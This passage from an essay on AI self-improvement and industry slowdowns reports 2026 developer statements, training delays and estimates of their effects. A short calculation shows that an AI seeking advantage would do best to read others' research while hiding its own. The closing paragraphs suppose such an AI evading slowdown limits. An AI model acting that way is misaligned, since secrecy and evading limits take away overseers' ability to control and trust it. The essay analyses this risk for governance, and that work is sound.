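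In another way, current practice looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. AI companies use their products to make better versions, and they don't share everything. In June 2026, Simon Willison (2026) quoted a complaint from AI researcher Jeremy Howard that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard proposed that everyone except the leading company be free to use the best model for frontier research.

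The earlier calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose four companies have equal resources and each puts 60% of them into research, for a total of 240 units. An AI at one company raises its share to 90%:

- If all four share their discoveries, the total rises to 270. Everyone moves 1.125 times as fast as before, and nobody pulls ahead.
- If the company cuts itself off, it has 90 units to work with, while the other three share 180. It moves half as fast as they do.
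- If it learns from the others but keeps its own discoveries secret, it benefits from 270 units and the others from 180. It moves 1.5 times as fast as they do.

An AI that wanted to get ahead would do best to read everyone else's research and hide its own. Isolating itself completely would help only if its own research were worth more than everyone else's combined. Companies already have commercial reasons to read others' research while hiding their own.

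### What developers say about slowing down

An AI's own wish to improve would matter more if developers chose to slow down. In 2026, the leading companies began to say that they should slow down, but they have not done so much so far.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, OpenAI said that rapid recursive self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", but it still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly speeding up research is the right collective choice. He hopes voluntary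 slowdowns will become common.

On September 12, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly and should pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within nine hours.

Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better if all held back but none wants to hold back alone. Anthropic and OpenAI had another reason to keep going, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than $1 trillion. OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed his company's share sale over safety concerns. In June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but nobody has yet built a reliable way to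 check. Amodei also says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by about six weeks, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring a similar but longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

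Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waits would delay two milestones. The estimates are very uncertain, and both assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
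| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The model's estimate is that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial". The delay may well be substantial for the company's business.

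In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude each had to wait 14 days, the total would be only 84 days.

Human incentives would still drive most progress under limits this short, and an AI would gain little by evading them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Over that time, an AI that wanted to improve would gain far more by evading the limits, so developers would need to know whether their systems had such a wish.
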